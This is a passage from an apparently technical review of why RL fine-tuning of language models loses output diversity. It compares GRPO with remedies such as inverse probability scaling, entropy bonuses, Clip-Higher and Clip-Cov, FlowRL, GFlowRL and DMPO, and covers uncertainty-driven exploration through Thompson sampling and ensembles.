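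The objective explains only part of this, though Sinha and colleagues attribute all of it to the objective. When rewards differ, the objective is the cause, because only the best answer maximises expected reward. But expected reward is the same however a policy divides its probability between equally rewarded answers, so the drift between them comes from the update rule. A different rule, the natural gradient, changes their log-ratio at a rate of aᵢ − aⱼ, which is zero when their rewards are equal. The drift also need not continue under a KL penalty, since the penalised optimum keeps the reference policy's ratio between equally rewarded answers.

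Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the probability of its outcome, which they estimate from the outcome's frequency in the group. Suppose five of eight attempts reach outcome A, two reach outcome B and one fails, and both outcomes have a reward of 1. A's frequency is 0.625 and B's is 0.25, so each A attempt earns 1.6 and each B attempt earns 4. Both outcomes then total 8, so training no longer favors A for being more common. In theory, each outcome's probability ends up proportional to its reward, as in a GFlowNet.

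On three sets of puzzles with known lists of valid solutions, samples from the model trained with inverse scaling covered 44% of the valid causal graphs, 90% of the three-dimensional structures and 61% of the logical rules, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% with GRPO. On one drug-design task, inverse scaling found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for the standard method.

These tasks suit the method because a program can tell when two attempts reach the same outcome. With essays, the designer would have to decide which ones count as the same. If the system treated every differently worded essay as a new outcome, each would have a frequency of one in eight, so all the rewards would grow by the same factor, which GRPO would cancel. Results also varied widely with the settings. Coverage of the causal graphs ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and the limit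 on how far to scale up rewards for rare outcomes.

### Entropy bonuses, clipping and reweighting

Other remedies try to slow the fall in entropy without changing the rewards for correct answers. After the collapse, Verma added a fixed entropy bonus to the search agent's objective. A small bonus didn't stop the collapse, while a large one made the agent produce incoherent text. No fixed value worked throughout training, because the pressure towards low entropy kept changing. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by using a bonus that grows while entropy is below a target and shrinks while it is above.

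Changing the limits on each update can also help. GRPO normally stops rewarding further increases once a token's probability has risen by 20% since the answers were sampled. A rewarded token at 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2%, while one at 80% can rise to 96%. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit, typically to 28%, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, it prevented collapse and increased entropy, while letting the probabilities of penalised tokens fall further caused the worst collapse. For Verma's agent, Clip-Higher only delayed the collapse.

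Verma then added Clip-Cov, a method from Cui and colleagues that blocks updates on a small share of the tokens with the highest covariance between probability and advantage. In this run the share was 2 tokens in 10,000. Entropy steadied, falling slowly from about 0.73 towards 0.64. Between steps 500 and 750, accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points.

But Clip-Cov doesn't always work. In Yu and colleagues' 7B run, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as answers grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly all the answers were then wrong, so the model had almost no successes to learn from. Clip-Cov couldn't fix this because it only limits harmful updates.

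Since rewarded tokens drive most of the fall in entropy, Jin and colleagues also proposed adjusting their weight during training based on the model's entropy. They report that this controls entropy while keeping performance competitive. Lowering the weight also makes the model learn less from its successes, so the weight has to change as training proceeds.

### Matching a reward distribution

Another group of methods trains the model to match a whole distribution of rewarded answers. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, adapted the training of GFlowNets to language models. Leaving out some adjustments for stability, FlowRL minimises

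(ln Z + ln π(y) − 15 r(y) − ln π₀(y))²,

where r is the reward after GRPO's normalisation and Z is a normaliser that a small extra network estimates for each prompt. The expression is zero for every reply when π(y) = π₀(y) exp(15 r(y)) / Z. This is the same kind of target as a KL penalty produces, so equally rewarded answers again keep their old ratio. FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the reply, which makes its exact target even more selective for long replies. Any extra variety must therefore come from how the model learns rather than from a new kind of target.

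*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the normaliser mattered by replacing the network's estimate of ln Z with random noise, and accuracy did not fall. The network had also destabilised training, with extremely large updates in 55 of 421 steps. GFlowRL drops the network, estimates ln Z by averaging over the answers already in the group, and limits the influence of extreme answers.

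The table shows a 7B model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests and how varied its solutions were, as rated from 1 to 5 by a language-model judge.

| Method | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | – |
| PPO | 32.0% | 1.15 |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 1.21 |
| FlowRL | 35.6% | 2.64 |
| FlowRL with random noise | 36.2% | – |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 3.93 |

GFlowRL's advantage isn't all due to distribution matching, since its accuracy fell to 37.0% without the limit on extreme answers. The advantage was also smaller on stronger models. On a model with 235 billion parameters, GFlowRL scored 83.4% after only 30 training steps, while GRPO scored 82.4% after 100. FlowRL failed to train that model.

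Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, propose DMPO, which gives each answer in a group a target share that grows exponentially with its reward. If two of four answers are right and DMPO's temperature is 1, each right answer gets 37% and each wrong one 13%. DMPO adds to GRPO's objective a penalty for the squared difference between these target shares and the shares implied by the model's probabilities. The penalty pushes the model to keep every successful answer in the group reasonably likely, but it does nothing for an approach that no answer in the group used.

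DMPO was tested on puzzles such as route planning, where many solutions are allowed but few are close to the best. Its solution quality was 43.9% on text puzzles and 43.1% on visual ones, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. On mathematics, the improvement was about 2%.

Li and colleagues say collapse happens because ordinary training minimises the "reverse" KL divergence D(π‖target), which can be small even when the model covers only one peak of the target. They prefer the "forward" divergence D(target‖π), which heavily penalises leaving a peak out. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that the direction matters for a simple bell curve because it can't cover two separate peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target in either direction, which makes both divergences zero. They also show that switching to a forward KL penalty doesn't guarantee variety, because the optimum can still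 concentrate on one answer. DMPO's results show that its extra penalty helps, but they don't settle which explanation is right, because the method changes more than the direction of the divergence.

Matching a distribution doesn't prevent collapse in practice either. In Sinha and colleagues' puzzles, FlowRL, a distribution-matching method, covered 13%, 27% and 11% of the valid solutions, about as few as GRPO. On a simple grid with several equally good destinations, both methods put most of their probability on just one of them.

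*Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (Wang, Lu and Wang, 2026) reports two kinds of collapse in language models trained as GFlowNets. In prefix collapse, the outputs begin almost identically. For example, a model asked for expressions that equal 24 might write 6 × 4, 6 × 3 + 6 and 6 × 5 − 6 but never one that starts with 8. In length bias, the outputs are consistently too short or too long.

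One paper identifies two reasons training stops exploring. The model receives a reward only at the end of a sequence, so it is hard to determine which early tokens contributed to it, and a few successful sequences keep reinforcing the beginnings they share. Training also reuses stored examples, usually those with the highest rewards, so the model learns from a narrow range of sequences. The paper's method passes some of the later reward back to each earlier point in a sequence, and chooses stored examples for variety and a range of lengths as well as reward. It improved both scores and diversity in molecule design. The target distribution was already spread out, so these failures came from the training process rather than the objective.

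### Which kind of entropy has gone?

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less random, so a fall in entropy can be good news. Yu and colleagues separate the possibilities. If p is the probability of a right answer, the entropy of the model's complete replies is

H = H(right or wrong) + p H(right answers) + (1 − p) H(wrong answers).

Suppose half of a model's replies are correct, split evenly between two methods, and the other half are split evenly among eight mistakes. The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3 bits. If training removes all the mistakes and keeps both methods, entropy falls to 1 bit. If training instead shifts all the correct replies to one method and keeps every mistake, entropy falls only to 2.5 bits. The second model is worse despite its higher entropy, because it uses only one correct method and still gets half its replies wrong.

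Wrong answers had higher entropy per token than right ones for all 12 trained models they reported. When they compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear for ten of the models. An entropy bonus may therefore preserve a lot of confusion along with useful alternatives. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy is a poor guide to performance. Lower entropy went with better results on a coding test and worse results on an instruction-following test, and the link was weaker on most mathematics tests.

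Yu and colleagues therefore counted how many different correct strategies each model still used. All the trained models they reported had lost some variety, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the original. Models that kept more strategies tended to do better when given 64 attempts, but this finding rests on only five or six models of each size. Counting strategies also requires a judge to decide when two solutions are different. The count is still a better check on exploration than total entropy, which doesn't distinguish a lost method from a corrected mistake.

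### Exploring because of uncertainty

An entropy bonus doesn't account for what an agent has learned about each action, so it encourages an action that has failed a thousand times as much as an equally unlikely action that the agent has hardly tried. Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, directs exploration towards actions that might be good. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's average reward. Before each choice, it draws one value for each action from these distributions and takes the action with the highest value. It then updates the distributions with the result.

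Suppose a gambling machine has two arms, and the agent starts out considering every payout rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for each. After arm A pays out on 6 of 10 pulls and arm B on 1 of 2, the agent's average estimates are 58% for A and 50% for B. An agent that always took the higher estimate would pull A, and if A kept paying at about that rate, it might never return to B. With Thompson sampling, B has a 38% chance of getting the higher draw and being pulled next.

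If A had paid out on 60 of 100 pulls and B on 50 of 100, the agent would choose B only 8% of the time. At 600 and 500 out of 1,000, it would choose B a few times in a million. Exploration ends because the agent has enough evidence that A is better. An agent with a fixed entropy bonus would keep pulling the worse arm at a steady rate.

The agent's only goal throughout is to win as often as possible. Its behaviour varies because it is uncertain about the arms, not because it has several values. Thompson sampling randomly draws a belief to act on, whereas ROSA randomly draws a reward function to score a set of replies.

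Narrow beliefs are a problem if they are wrong or out of date. If arm B began to pay out 90% of the time after the agent had pulled each arm a thousand times, the agent would probably take a very long time to notice. A designer who expects changes can have the agent give less weight to old results, so that its beliefs never become completely certain.

Uncertainty is much harder to track in a large neural network, because nobody can compute exact probabilities for all the settings that fit the data. A common substitute is an ensemble. In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues trained several outputs of one network on different random selections of the agent's experience. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one output at random and follows its estimates throughout. This lets it carry out a long plan to reach somewhere new, whereas random noise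 at each step would often undo its progress.

The members of an ensemble can come to agree too much, as reward models from the same pretraining run do. If an agent has received no rewards so far, every member may learn to predict zero reward everywhere, including in places the agent has never visited. The ensemble then appears certain about those places without any evidence, and gives the agent no reason to explore them.

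*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) reduced this problem by adding a different fixed random function to each member. In places the agent has visited, training teaches each member to cancel its random function, so the predictions agree. In unvisited places, the random functions aren't canceled, so the predictions still differ. For example, one member might predict 0.4 for an unvisited room and another −0.1, and an agent that follows the first member will visit the room. If the room is empty, training corrects the 0.4 prediction and the disagreement about the room disappears.

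GRPO, MARA and FlowRL do not keep this kind of estimate of which untried replies would earn a reward. A language model's token probabilities can't replace it, because they measure how often the model will write something, not how much evidence it has about the result. A model might give two methods a probability of 1% each, one because it has failed many times and the other because it has hardly ever been tried. Only the second is worth exploring, but the probabilities alone don't distinguish it from the first.
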